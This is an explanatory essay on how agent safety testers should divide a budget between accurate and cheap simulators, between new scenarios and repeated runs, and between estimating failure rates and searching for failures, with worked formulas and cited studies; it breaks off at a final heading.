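# Simulator Accuracy versus Number of Test Episodes in Agent Safety Testing

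## What does a tester give up by choosing accuracy or quantity?

Agent safety testing means putting an autonomous system through trial runs to learn whether and how it does harm. The system may be the software of a driverless car, a robot, or a language-model agent, which is a language model that reads files, sends emails or runs code for someone. Trials in the real world are expensive and can hurt people, so testers run most of them in artificial environments. These environments range from crude ones to detailed reproductions of the real world, and the more detailed ones usually cost more.

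A team with $6,000 to spend on testing a driving system could buy 300 runs at $20 each in a detailed simulator, with realistic camera images and tyre physics, or 30,000 runs at 20 cents each in a crude one. (These prices are illustrative; real price gaps vary enormously.) Each detailed run is better evidence of how the system would behave on the road, but the crude runs can cover a hundred times as many situations.

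An episode is one run of the agent in a test environment, from start to verdict. A scenario is the situation an episode starts from, such as a pedestrian stepping out 20 metres ahead, and a tester can run the same scenario many times or in several environments. Fidelity is how closely a test environment reproduces the features of the real one that affect the agent's behaviour and the verdict. The failure rate is the share of episodes that end in failure when scenarios occur as often as they do in real use. The budget is the resource that runs out first, and the cost per episode is how much of it one episode uses. In the example the budget is money. Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed testing experts at nine driving companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), and two of them named time, equipment and development schedules as the limit.

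The team's estimate of the failure rate can be wrong in two ways. Variance is the error that comes from running a limited number of episodes. A second batch of 300 would give a somewhat different estimate, and larger batches would differ less from one another. Bias is the error that remains however many episodes the team runs in the same environment, because the environment differs from the road. Thirty thousand crude episodes leave very little variance but do not reduce the bias. The usual measure of total error, the mean squared error, is the bias squared plus the variance.

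Bias can be large. *SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two driving policies, the programs that turn observations into steering and braking. One learned in a crude model where cars follow simple equations of motion, without suspension or sideways slip, and the other learned in a simulator with rigid-body physics. Zhu and colleagues ran both policies in both environments, with 624 cars on the same 64 road layouts, and counted the cars that hit another car.

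| Policy trained in | Collisions in the crude model | Collisions in the physics model |
|---|---|---|
| Crude model | 3.4% | 14.7% |
| Physics model | 48.2% | 4.6% |

A tester with only the crude model would have picked the wrong policy, and by a wide margin. More episodes would not have helped, since with 624 cars the standard error is at most about two percentage points (if the cars' outcomes are independent). The experiment probably exaggerates the problem an ordinary tester has, because each policy had adapted to the simulator it trained in. The physics model may also be inaccurate, since Zhu and colleagues have not checked its friction against measured braking. Still, the table shows that the same crude model can understate one system's collisions and overstate another's, so a tester can't correct for its errors by adding a safety margin in one direction.

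*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a mapping of 235 studies, names two effects of simulator inaccuracy, false confidence and false alarms. A simulator more benign than reality produces false confidence because real failures never appear in it. False alarms are failures that appear in the simulator but not in reality, and engineers who pursue them end up fixing the simulator's quirks.

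### Estimating a rate and finding failures

Which error matters more depends on what the tester wants to know. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, put the difference in symbols. Let x stand for everything the environment contributes to an episode, including chance events along the way. Let f(x) be the resulting course of events, and ψ the safety property, for instance "the car does not hit a pedestrian". A failure is any violation of ψ. Failure search, which Corso and colleagues call falsification, looks for

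any x such that f(x) violates ψ.

Estimating the failure rate means computing

P_fail = E[ 1{f(x) violates ψ} ],

where the indicator 1{…} equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over x drawn with its real-world probability p(x). That probability plays no part in the definition of failure search. A tester who is hunting for failures may draw scenarios from anywhere, in any proportion. A tester who wants a rate needs the mix of scenarios to match real use, or else has to correct for the mismatch.

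Corso and colleagues also describe a task between search and estimation, finding the most likely failure, which is a search that does use p(x). They recommend search for finding unknown faults and a probability estimate for acceptance and certification. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by some of the same researchers (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues), also treats search and estimation separately.

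The best split of the same $6,000 can differ between the two goals. Suppose the driving system fails in 2% of accurate episodes and 3% of crude ones, and assume for now that the accurate simulator gives the true rate. If the team spends everything on accurate episodes, its estimate has a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points, all from variance. If it spends everything on crude episodes, the typical error is about 1.0 points, nearly all from bias. The accurate episodes' small advantage would grow with a bigger budget, because running more episodes reduces variance but not bias.

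Suppose the system also has a fault nobody knows about. It shows up once in 1,000 accurate episodes but only once in 2,000 crude ones, because the crude simulator reproduces it poorly. Three hundred accurate episodes have a 26% chance of containing it at least once. The team could instead spend $3,000 on 15,000 crude episodes, which would yield about 450 failures, seven or eight of them due to the fault. The remaining $3,000 pays for re-running 150 of those failures, picked at random, in the accurate simulator. There is about a 92% chance that at least one of the 150 comes from the fault, and if the fault reproduces there, the team has found and confirmed it.

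Those 150 accurate episodes do little to improve the estimate, though, because the team chose scenarios that had already failed in the crude simulator. It learns nothing from them about scenarios that passed there but would have failed in the accurate one. The advantage in finding the fault also depends on the crude simulator producing the fault, which it may not be able to do. If the fault is in the software that interprets camera images, and the crude simulator has no camera, no number of crude episodes will find it.

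### The range of environments

The driving environments that need the least computation move a car with a few geometric equations, usually the "bicycle model", which computes position and heading from speed and steering angle. They also assume perfect perception, giving the driving software the exact position of every car and pedestrian. Detailed simulators such as CARLA compute the forces on the vehicle and generate camera images or laser-scanner readings, from which the software must detect cars and pedestrians.

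After that, engineers bring in real parts. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, a physical control computer receives simulated inputs. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a physical car reacts to a partly or wholly virtual environment. Tests on proving grounds and public roads come last. Eight of the nine experts interviewed by Song and colleagues described some version of this progression, though they often go back to simulation when the software changes. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes regulations that require manufacturers to demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and to show that their virtual test tools are credible.

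Driving tests can mix real and simulated parts, so they don't all fit on a single scale from least to most accurate. Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a driving test into six components, each of which can be real or simulated: the road and weather, the other road users, sensing, localisation (working out where the car is), the vehicle's motion, and the computer and software that control it. A test with a physical car and virtual pedestrians reproduces braking more accurately than pure simulation does, but it may reproduce pedestrians no better.

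For language agents, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five levels. The lowest consists of recorded logs, with no live agent. At the second, another language model writes the tools' replies, so if the agent asks for the inbox, that model invents one. At the third, sandboxes give the agent working tools in isolation, often simplified ones with made-up data. At the fourth, containers run real software, closed off from the rest of the machine. At the highest, the agent acts on live websites and services. Of the 40 safety benchmarks in the survey, 34 use sandboxes, four use containers, one is live and one uses a model to emulate the tools.

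Testers have good reasons to avoid live services, the most accurate option. An agent on a live service can do damage that nobody can undo, and the tester controls very little of what the agent encounters. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a joint exercise of the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, mostly used local copies of tools for these reasons. The copies also let the researchers set the timestamps on files and messages to fit each scenario. Slack, the workplace chat service, was too hard to imitate, so they connected the agent to a real Slack workspace, and a single episode could mix a mock database with live chat.

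### Which parts of fidelity matter

Fidelity has several parts: physics, sensor readings, the state and timing of tools, the behaviour of other people, and the mix of scenarios. An environment can be excellent in one and very poor in another. A discrepancy matters if it changes the agent's behaviour or the verdict, which depends on the agent and on the question being tested. The experts whom Song and colleagues interviewed said that a driving simulator may be adequate for testing how a car plans its path but useless for testing how it perceives the road.

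Lambertenghi and colleagues compare a real camera recording with a simulated version of a similar scene and mark four visible differences, including the road markings and the look of the vehicles. There is little research on whether such differences would make a car brake late. Of the 235 studies in the mapping, only 61 report measurements from more than one family, such as sensor readings together with driving behaviour, and even those do not establish which differences change a test's verdict.

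Timing is easy to overlook in tests of language agents. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "tool-call fidelity" for how well a sandbox preserves both the results of a tool call and the time it takes. When many sandboxes share one machine, a call that requests ten processor cores may get six. The delay does not harm the work of an agent that is correcting a spelling mistake in a document. But an agent trying to make a program run faster relies on measured times, and crowding can make the slower version look faster. In the paper's experiments, overcrowding raised agents' final scores on some tasks and lowered them on others.

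The environment also includes other people, such as the drivers and pedestrians around a car or the user who answers an office agent's questions. Baek and colleagues had another language model play the user, and found that it needed background on each scenario to stay in role and avoid inventing things. The mix of scenarios can distort an estimate even when every episode is simulated perfectly. If a tenth of the test drives take place in snow but only a hundredth of real drives do, the raw failure rate will be wrong unless the car copes equally well with snow and other conditions.

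### Building costs and running costs

An environment costs something to build, once, and something more for every episode. With a budget B, a building cost F and a cost per episode c, the tester can afford

n = (B − F) / c

episodes. A high F hurts most in a small study, whereas a high c hurts at every size.

For language agents, building the test environment is often the larger obstacle. A benchmark survey by Li and colleagues puts evaluation at about 15 minutes with emulated tools and about 8 hours with a real sandbox. Its source is the work on ToolEmu, the system that introduced the emulated approach. If those 8 hours are mainly set-up, they matter a lot to someone trying a single idea, but they come to less than half a minute per episode over 1,000 episodes. Larger environments take far more work. According to *SpecOps* (2026), OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on full desktop operating systems,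 took over 1,800 person-hours, or nearly five hours a task. In driving, engineers may likewise have to fit the car with cameras, positioning units and equipment for reading its internal signals before a full-vehicle test.

Each test episode on a robot takes a lot of human work, because people have to put the objects back, label the outcome, correct the robot and watch for danger. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) points out that these are different kinds of work even when a study combines them into one number, and that studies rarely report robot time.

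Computing time per episode is easier to measure in software, but the result depends heavily on what is included. Zhu and colleagues found that simulation steps with simple vehicle motion ran about 3,300 times as fast as steps with rigid-body physics on the same graphics card. They warn that the two figures are not directly comparable, partly because the physics figure includes the driving policy's computation. For complete tests, *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) found that a simpler simulator was only 1.8 to 4 times faster than an accurate one. A likely reason is that a complete test also has to run the driving software, which a simpler simulator does not speed up.

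The same problem is worse for language agents, because the tester pays for the model's own computation whatever the environment. In the TideSand work, Li and colleagues ran three OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, and measured how much of the total cost came from the sandbox's processors and memory. The share was 16.4% for GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% for GPT-6 Luna. Even if the environment were free, the same budget would therefore cover only 1.2 times as many episodes with GPT-6 Sol, and 3.9 times as many with GPT-6 Luna. Emulated tools add their own cost, because the tester also pays for every reply the second model writes. At these costs, a cruder environment for a language agent saves mostly on construction and can't provide the hundred-to-one exchange in the driving example.

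## How should the budget be split if only one simulator is used?

Many simulators can run at different levels of detail. A tester can shorten the time step or render sharper images, but each episode then takes more compute. If the whole budget goes to one level, the tester only has to choose that level, because the compute each episode takes determines how many episodes fit in the budget.

Without building costs, a budget B pays for n = B/c episodes at a cost of c each. Let σ² be the variance of a single verdict. For a yes/no verdict with failure rate p it equals p(1 − p), so a 5% failure rate gives 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Averaging n independent episodes divides that variance by n, and the mean squared error becomes

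MSE(c) = bias(c)² + σ²c/B.

A higher c lowers the bias and raises the variance. Finding the best c requires some assumption about how fast the bias falls, and the usual one is a power law:

bias(c) = k·c^(−a).

Here k is the bias of an episode that costs one unit, and a is the rate at which money buys accuracy. With a = 1, doubling the cost halves the bias. Setting the derivative of the mean squared error to zero gives

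2a·k²·c^(−2a−1) = σ²/B,

and solving for c gives the best cost per episode:

c* = (2a·k²·B/σ²)^(1/(2a+1)).

Multiplying both sides of the derivative condition by c shows that the variance is 2a times the squared bias at the best value of c. When a = 1, the squared bias should therefore make up a third of the mean squared error. *From rough path estimates to multilevel Monte Carlo* (2013) gives the same share for ordinary Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by averaging random runs. It also warns against the habit of giving bias and variance equal shares.

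For a true failure rate of 5%, k = 0.1, a = 1 and a budget of 10,000 units, the formula gives a best cost of about 16 units per episode, which allows about 620 episodes. The table compares this choice with others and gives errors in percentage points.

| Cost per episode | Episodes | Bias | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| 8 | 1,250 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
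| 16 | about 620 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 32 | about 310 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The tester doesn't need to spend exactly 16 units per episode. Spending half as much raises the total error by about 30%, and spending twice as much raises it by about 19%. The crudest setting has nine times the error of the best one, whereas the setting that uses 100 units only doubles it. Under these assumptions, a tester who is unsure should lean towards accuracy. A wrong guess about k also does little damage. If the true k were 0.2, a tester who had planned for 0.1 would have an error about 12% larger than necessary.

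### Time steps and runs

The classical solution comes from finance. In *Efficient Monte Carlo Simulation of Security Prices*, Duffie and Glynn (1995) studied how to price a security by simulating many random paths of the market, with continuous time divided into steps. More steps per path reduce the bias, and more paths reduce the variance, but both use computer time. Duffie and Glynn worked out the best way to split computer time between steps and paths for first-order methods, where a = 1, and for second- and higher-order methods.

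Haugh's lecture notes *Simulating Stochastic Differential Equations* (2017) derive the rule with the number of steps per path, m, in place of c, because the computation each path requires is proportional to m. The best m grows as B^(1/(2a+1)) and the best number of paths, n, grows as B^(2a/(2a+1)), so n grows as m^(2a). For a = 1, the number of paths should quadruple whenever the number of steps per path doubles.

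In the worked example, increasing the budget eightfold to 80,000 units doubles the best cost per episode from about 16 to about 32, since c* grows as the cube root of B. This budget covers about 2,480 episodes, four times the original 620, and the error falls by half. An unbiased simulator would need only four times the budget to halve its error, because it would have no bias to reduce.

*A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (Gupta and Juneja, 2026) still uses this rule to choose time steps. It also cites a proof that the Euler scheme, the simplest stepping method, has a = 1 for yes/no outcomes under suitable regularity conditions. That is encouraging for safety testing, where the verdict is usually yes or no.

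But *a* can be much smaller than 1. Haugh gives the example of the highest point a randomly jittering path reaches, where *a* cannot exceed one half because the path may peak between two time steps. Safety verdicts often depend on extremes of this kind, such as whether the gap between a car and a pedestrian ever closed. Cars move more smoothly than share prices, so the reduction in *a* should be smaller for them, but *a* may still be below 1.

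Haugh also reproduces Andersen's figures for a standard model of share prices with changing volatility. The correct price of one ten-year option in the model is 23.69. With one common way of handling negative values of the simulated variance, a million paths of 100 steps each give 45.1. Paths of 1,000 steps give 34.6, which is still more than 40% too high. The bias halves when the computation per path rises tenfold, so a is only about 0.3. Another way of handling the negative values gives 28.3 with 100 steps and 24.8 with 1,000, so a is about 0.6. A small programming choice can therefore change both the size of the bias and how fast it falls.

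Haugh recommends that a tester who does not know the bias start with a modest number of steps and runs, then repeatedly double the steps and quadruple the runs until the estimates and their confidence intervals stabilize. Two or three rounds are usually enough. In Andersen's example, the estimates would keep drifting, which would reveal the problem.

### Choosing between two simulators

More often the tester has two finished simulators and no dial between them. Suppose the cheap one costs c_L per episode and has bias b, and the accurate one costs c_H and has none. If both have about the same σ², the cheap simulator has the lower mean squared error when

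b² + σ²c_L/B < σ²c_H/B,

which rearranges to

B < σ²(c_H − c_L)/b².

The accurate simulator gives the better estimate only when the budget exceeds this break-even value. In the driving example, an episode costs $20 in the accurate simulator and 20 cents in the cheap one, and their failure rates are 2% and 3%, so the break-even budget is 0.0196 × 19.80/0.01², or about $3,900. The team had $6,000, so the accurate simulator gave a slightly better estimate.

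When the cheap simulator costs very little, it is the better choice as long as its bias is smaller than the standard error the accurate simulator would have at the same budget. Lowering its price further hardly helps. Even if its episodes were free, the break-even budget in the example would rise by only about $40, while halving its bias would quadruple that budget to about $15,500. A team that wants more from its cheap simulator should therefore reduce its bias before trying to make it faster.

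If neither simulator is biased, the choice between them doesn't depend on the budget. *Monte Carlo methods for security pricing* (Boyle, Broadie and Glasserman, 1997) shows that the better method is then the one with the smaller product of variance and cost per run. If both are biased, the difference between their squared biases replaces b² in the formula. If their variances are similar, a simulator that is both more expensive and more biased is worse at every budget.

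For language agents, the break-even budget can be very small because a cheaper environment saves little. Based on the TideSand measurements, it would save at most 16.4% per episode with GPT-6 Sol. With the same bias of one percentage point and failure rate of 2%, the accurate environment would be the better choice for any budget that covers more than about 32 accurate episodes, compared with about 194 in the driving example.

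The break-even budget also depends on the cost of building the simulators. It would rise from about $3,900 to about $5,900 if the accurate driving simulator needed $2,000 of set-up work. For a language-agent sandbox, the set-up cost alone may determine which simulator is the better choice.

### The error floor

The root mean squared error cannot fall below the bias, however many episodes the tester runs, and it gets close to the bias after relatively few. At a failure rate of 5% and a bias of one percentage point, the variance equals the squared bias after 475 episodes, and the root mean squared error is 1.4 points. Ten times as many episodes would reduce it to 1.05 points, and infinitely many would reduce it to 1.0.

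A confidence interval that ignores the bias becomes less likely to contain the true rate as the number of episodes grows. In the driving example, 30,000 crude episodes would give an estimate of 3% with a margin of about 0.2 points either way, so the interval would almost certainly exclude the true rate of 2%.

If a language model judges the test episodes, running more episodes doesn't reduce the error that comes from that judge's general strictness. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studied tests in which a language model judges other models' answers. On 141 items from AILuminate, a benchmark for unsafe answers, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements between judges about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Using three judges and three wordings of the prompt cut the projected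 standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Increasing this to five wordings and eight repeats cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the cost. Unlike a simulator's bias, error from the judge can be reduced by averaging over several judges, but averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the judges share.

All of these formulas take the bias as an input, but testers rarely know it, and measuring it can cost more than the decision is worth. In the driving example, the team would need 784 episodes in the accurate simulator, costing $15,680, to estimate its failure rate with a standard error of half a percentage point. That is four times the break-even budget, and those episodes would already give the team a good estimate without the crude simulator. Running the same scenarios in both simulators can make measuring the bias much cheaper, and the team can also use the paired results to correct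 the crude estimate, as with control variates.

The power law is doubtful too. It suits time steps, where one number controls accuracy and the error shrinks towards zero. A driving simulator with no camera has the same gap however finely it computes the car's motion, and the resulting bias may vanish all at once when someone adds a camera. The bias also depends on the driving policy, as the two policies in the *SceneFactory* experiment showed. A value of k measured on last year's driving software may therefore be wrong for this year's, even in sign. The formula is most useful for ruling out extreme choices, such as the first and last rows of the table above, and can't justify choosing 16 over 20.

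### New scenarios or more repeats

After choosing a simulator, the tester still has to decide whether to run a few scenarios many times or many scenarios once. Repeat runs can be useful because an agent may pass a scenario on one run and fail it on the next.

Each scenario has its own probability of failure. Let τ² be the variance of these probabilities across scenarios, and ω² the average variance between repeated runs of one scenario. (For one run per scenario, τ² + ω² is the σ² of the earlier formulas.) With m scenarios and r runs of each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

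τ²/m + ω²/(mr).

Repeats shrink only the part with ω². If each scenario costs s to set up and each run costs c, the budget is B = m(s + rc). Substituting for m gives a variance of

(τ² + ω²/r)(s + rc)/B,

which is smallest when

r* = √(sω²/(cτ²)).

Scenarios should be repeated more when they are expensive to set up or the agent is erratic. If new scenarios cost nothing to set up, r* is zero, which in practice means running each scenario once. If the agent and simulator behave the same way every time a scenario is run, ω² is zero and repeats waste money.

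*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the case where new scenarios are free, using 400 runs and a variance between tasks (τ²) five times the variance between runs of the same task (ω²). Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. By the same formula, running 400 tasks once each would lower it by a further 47%.

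The share of variance that lies within scenarios has to be measured. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents with web search 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that need reasoning and tools. Differences between questions accounted for between 30% of the variance (GPT-4o on the hardest questions) and 77% (GPT-5 on the easiest). If setting up a scenario costs as much as 25 runs, the best number of runs per scenario is about eight for GPT-4o on the hardest questions and about three for GPT-5 on the easiest. On the same budget, running GPT-4o only once on each of the hardest questions would give a standard error about 40% larger than running it eight times on each.

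Language models that write short programs are more consistent. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems, with two styles of prompt and five runs of each. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. Using the same formula for r*, Zhou and colleagues found that repeats are worthwhile once adding a new problem uses more of the budget than about 3.5 runs, and that five runs per problem would be best if adding one used as much as about 88 runs.

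These figures may be low for agents, because the models answered in a single turn and at a setting that makes their output fairly predictable. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a coding agent that ran five times on 32 test points. It passed 15 every time and failed one every time, but its results on the other 16 varied. The researchers chose a mid-range model to expose such variation, so the typical share is probably below half.

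Real agent tests differ widely in how they split the budget between scenarios and repeats. Baek and colleagues used 12 scenarios and ran each ten times per model. If the GAIA variance shares applied, ten repeats would be most efficient for scenarios that each cost as much to build as 44 to 340 runs. That cost is plausible for hand-built scenarios with mock files and messages. But if failure probabilities vary across scenarios with a standard deviation of 30 points, an estimate from only 12 scenarios has a standard error of about nine points, however often each scenario is run.

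*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) favours breadth. It covers 155 cases in its main test and runs 60 of them three times to check stability. The overall rate of successful attacks stayed fairly stable, and 16 of the 30 risk categories had the same number of successful attacks in every run. Repeating only a subset is sensible when the budget for repeats is small, although an unchanged total may hide cases that switched between success and failure.

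A tester can estimate τ² and ω² from a pilot. Zhou and colleagues recommend running each problem two or three times at first, then spending most of the remaining money on new problems. The exact number of repeats matters little. In their data, running each problem five times when 16 would have been best widened the interval by only 1.3%.

Sometimes the supply of scenarios runs out. In Messing's experiment with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, spending the budget only on new questions stopped reducing the error once all the available questions had been used. An adaptive plan that then switched to new wordings of the prompt ended up with about half the error. At every budget, repeating each question three times from the start gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the adaptive plan's error.

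The formula for r* also assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of real use. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) distinguishes an agent's score on a fixed list of tasks from its score on the wider population the list is supposed to represent. Enough repeats can make the score on the list as precise as desired, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about tasks that aren't on the list or correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

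### Repeats for finding failures

Repeats are more useful to a tester who wants to know which scenarios can fail. A scenario with failure probability p has a 1 − (1 − p)^r chance of failing at least once in r runs, so one that fails 2% of the time has only a 10% chance of failing in five runs, but a 95% chance in 150. Whether ten failures come from ten scenarios or from one doesn't affect the average failure rate, but it matters a great deal for finding which scenarios can fail. Once a scenario has failed, it needs no more runs except to confirm or diagnose the fault.

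Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested how much the two goals differ. They gave two small language models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, the 5,694 prompts of AIRBench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies. Each model answered every prompt five times, and 150 times in a separate experiment. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each answer was unsafe.

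Broadwater and Broadwater then trained a program to predict failures from the wording and meaning of the prompts, using only the five-run results. They scored each prompt with a version trained on prompts with other intents, so that it could not copy the results of close variants. They took the prompts with no failures in five runs, ranked them by predicted risk, and checked how many of the top 10% failed in the 150-run experiment.

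| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed at least once, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts that passed all 5 runs but failed in the 150 | 790 | 214 |
| Of these, number in the top 10% of the ranking | 201 | 40 |
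| Number expected in a random 10% | 79 | 21 |

Thirty times as many runs left the failure rate almost unchanged, so the extra runs did very little to improve the estimate. But the number of prompts known to fail doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. The ranking found 2.54 times as many hidden failures as random selection would for Qwen, and 1.87 times as many for Gemma. A much simpler method, picking the prompts most similar in meaning to ones that had already failed, did nearly as well, at 2.40 times for Qwen and 1.68 times for Gemma.

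Some of the hidden failures may be mistakes by the judge. One of the researchers scored 200 answers by hand and agreed with the judge on 80% of them. Even rare false alarms add up over 150 runs. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000, 14% of perfectly safe prompts would have at least one "failure". The share of hidden failures was 16% for Qwen and only 3.8% for Gemma. False alarms must therefore have been rarer than one in 1,000 on most of Gemma's answers, but many of Qwen's hidden failures could still be false alarms.

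The comparison with random selection also favors the ranked plan. Following up the top tenth of Qwen's prompts took about 74,000 answers. The same number would have covered 15 more runs of every prompt that had passed, and 15 runs have a 26% chance of catching a prompt that fails 2% of the time. The ranked plan found 25% of the hidden failures. Unless most of those failures occurred in less than about 2% of runs, spreading the runs evenly would have found as many or more. Broadwater and Broadwater did not test this, and they do not claim to have found the best allocation. Their result is good evidence that prompts with the same clean record differ in risk, and that the differences are partly predictable. A tester could use such a ranking to decide which prompts get the next few runs, and stop running each one when it fails.

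Even when the goal is to find failures, new scenarios come first if they are easy to build. In the five-run test, Qwen gave about 37 answers for every failing prompt found. Among the prompts that passed that test, the 150-run test needed about 935 answers for each new failing prompt, and the ranking reduced this to about 370. Testing more prompts of the same kind would have found more failures per answer than any of these repeats. Repeating each scenario many times makes sense when the list of scenarios is fixed or each one is hard to build, and when a single failure in a particular scenario would be serious enough that the tester has to know about it.

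## When does it pay to mix cheap and accurate episodes?

A tester can use an accurate simulator to produce an estimate and a simulator that needs less compute to reduce the estimate's variance. This method, called a control variate, uses correlated measurements from the second simulator to tell whether a sample of runs on the accurate one happened to be easier or harder than usual.

The tester draws scenarios at random, in the proportions that occur in real use. The first m₁ scenarios go through both simulators, which gives m₁ paired runs. Further scenarios go through the cheap simulator alone, until it has run m₂ in total. Let A be the accurate simulator's failure rate in the paired scenarios, C₁ the cheap simulator's failure rate in the same scenarios, and C₂ its failure rate in all m₂. The estimate is

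A + α(C₂ − C₁),

where α is a weight that the tester chooses.

Suppose the driving team from the earlier example runs 2,108 scenarios in the crude simulator and repeats 279 of them in the accurate one. In these 279 paired scenarios, the accurate simulator records 8 failures (2.9%) and the crude one records 11 (3.9%). The crude simulator's failure rate over all 2,108 scenarios is 3.0%, so the paired scenarios were evidently harder than average, and the accurate simulator's 2.9% is probably too high as well. With a weight of 0.49, the corrected estimate is 2.4%.

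C₁ and C₂ both estimate the cheap simulator's own failure rate, so their difference is zero on average and the correction adds no bias, however poor the cheap simulator is. Even if the simulator's verdicts were coin tosses, the correction would add noise but the estimate would still be right on average. Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger prove this for any number of cheap simulators in *Optimal Model Management for Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimation*, without assuming any limit on the simulators' errors.

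The estimate is unbiased only relative to the accurate simulator, which Peherstorfer and colleagues treat as the truth. If the accurate simulator's failure rate is half a percentage point below the rate on the road, the combined estimate will be half a point too low on average. Running more episodes in the less accurate simulator can't reveal this bias. To remove it, testers would have to replace the accurate simulator with real trials in the formula.

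The paired scenarios also have to be a random sample, so the team can't use the 150 failures from the crude simulator that it re-ran in the accurate one to look for faults.

### How much variance the cheap runs remove

Let w₁ be the cost of an accurate run and w₂ the cost of a cheap one. Let σ₁² and σ₂² be the variances of their verdicts, and ρ the correlation between the two verdicts on the same scenario. The best weight is α = ρσ₁/σ₂, and with it the variance of the estimate is

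σ₁²[(1 − ρ²)/m₁ + ρ²/m₂].

The cheap simulator accounts for a share ρ² of the accurate verdict's variance, and a large number of cheap runs averages that share away. Only accurate runs can reduce the rest. For a fixed budget w₁m₁ + w₂m₂, the variance is smallest when

m₂/m₁ = √(w₁ρ²/(w₂(1 − ρ²))).

Relative to spending the whole budget on accurate runs, the variance is then

(√(1 − ρ²) + √(w₂ρ²/w₁))².

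The table applies these formulas to two cheap simulators, one that costs a fiftieth as much as the accurate simulator and one that costs a quarter as much.

| Correlation | Cheap runs per accurate run, cost ratio 50 | Variance left, cost ratio 50 | Variance left, cost ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 99% | no gain |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 88% | no gain |
| 0.7 | 6.9 | 66% | no gain |
| 0.9 | 14.6 | 32% | 78% |
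| 0.99 | 49.6 | 8% | 40% |

A moderate correlation between the two simulators reduces variance surprisingly little, even when an accurate episode costs 50 times as much as a cheap one. Making the cheap simulator cheaper doesn't help much either, because even free runs would leave a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance, which is 19% at a correlation of 0.9.

Mixing pays only if √(1 − ρ²) + √(w₂ρ²/w₁) is less than 1. Writing q for w₂/w₁, this is the same as requiring

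ρ > 2√q/(1 + q),

or about 0.28 at a cost ratio of 50. Peherstorfer and colleagues also give a weaker condition, w₁/w₂ > (1 − ρ²)/ρ², which is easy to mistake for this one. It only guarantees that the best mixture contains more cheap runs than accurate ones. At a cost ratio of 50, a correlation of 0.2 satisfies it, yet the mixture would have 1.6% more variance than accurate runs alone, because the cheap runs use money that would have bought accurate ones.

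In the driving example, an accurate run costs 100 times as much as a crude one, and the failure rates are 2% in the accurate simulator and 3% in the crude one. Suppose three quarters of the scenarios that fail in the accurate simulator also fail in the crude one, which makes the correlation 0.60. The best plan for $6,000 is the one above, with 279 accurate runs and 2,108 crude ones. Compared with spending the whole budget on accurate runs, it cuts the variance by 26% and lowers the standard error from 0.81 percentage points to 0.69. If the same budget also had to cover building the crude simulator, a cost of more than about $1,600 would cancel the gain.

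This plan spends 93% of the money on accurate runs. A team looking for unknown faults would want a very different split. The fault that shows up once in 2,000 crude episodes has a 65% chance of appearing in the plan's 2,108 crude episodes, but it would be hidden among about 63 crude failures. The plan also leaves no money to re-run the episodes that failed only in the crude simulator.

When the accurate simulator is not much slower than the faster one, mixing their episodes pays only if their results are very highly correlated. At the speed ratios of 1.8 and 4 from the SimFusion experiments, the correlation must exceed 0.96 and 0.80 respectively. The requirement is even stricter for language agents. Based on the TideSand cost measurements, even an environment that added nothing to the cost of running the model would have to produce verdicts with a correlation above 0.996 for GPT-6 Sol and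 above 0.81 for GPT-6 Luna.

For language agents, a better control variate may be one that doesn't run the agent. Peherstorfer and colleagues point out that their method also works with expert opinions or lookup tables in place of a model that needs little compute. A program that predicts failure from the text of a scenario, like the one Broadwater and Broadwater trained to rank prompts, uses almost no compute per scenario. If its predictions had a correlation of 0.5 with the agent's verdicts, they would remove about a quarter of the variance. The tester would have to train it on other episodes so that it didn't memorize the results it was meant to correct.

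### Agreement is not correlation

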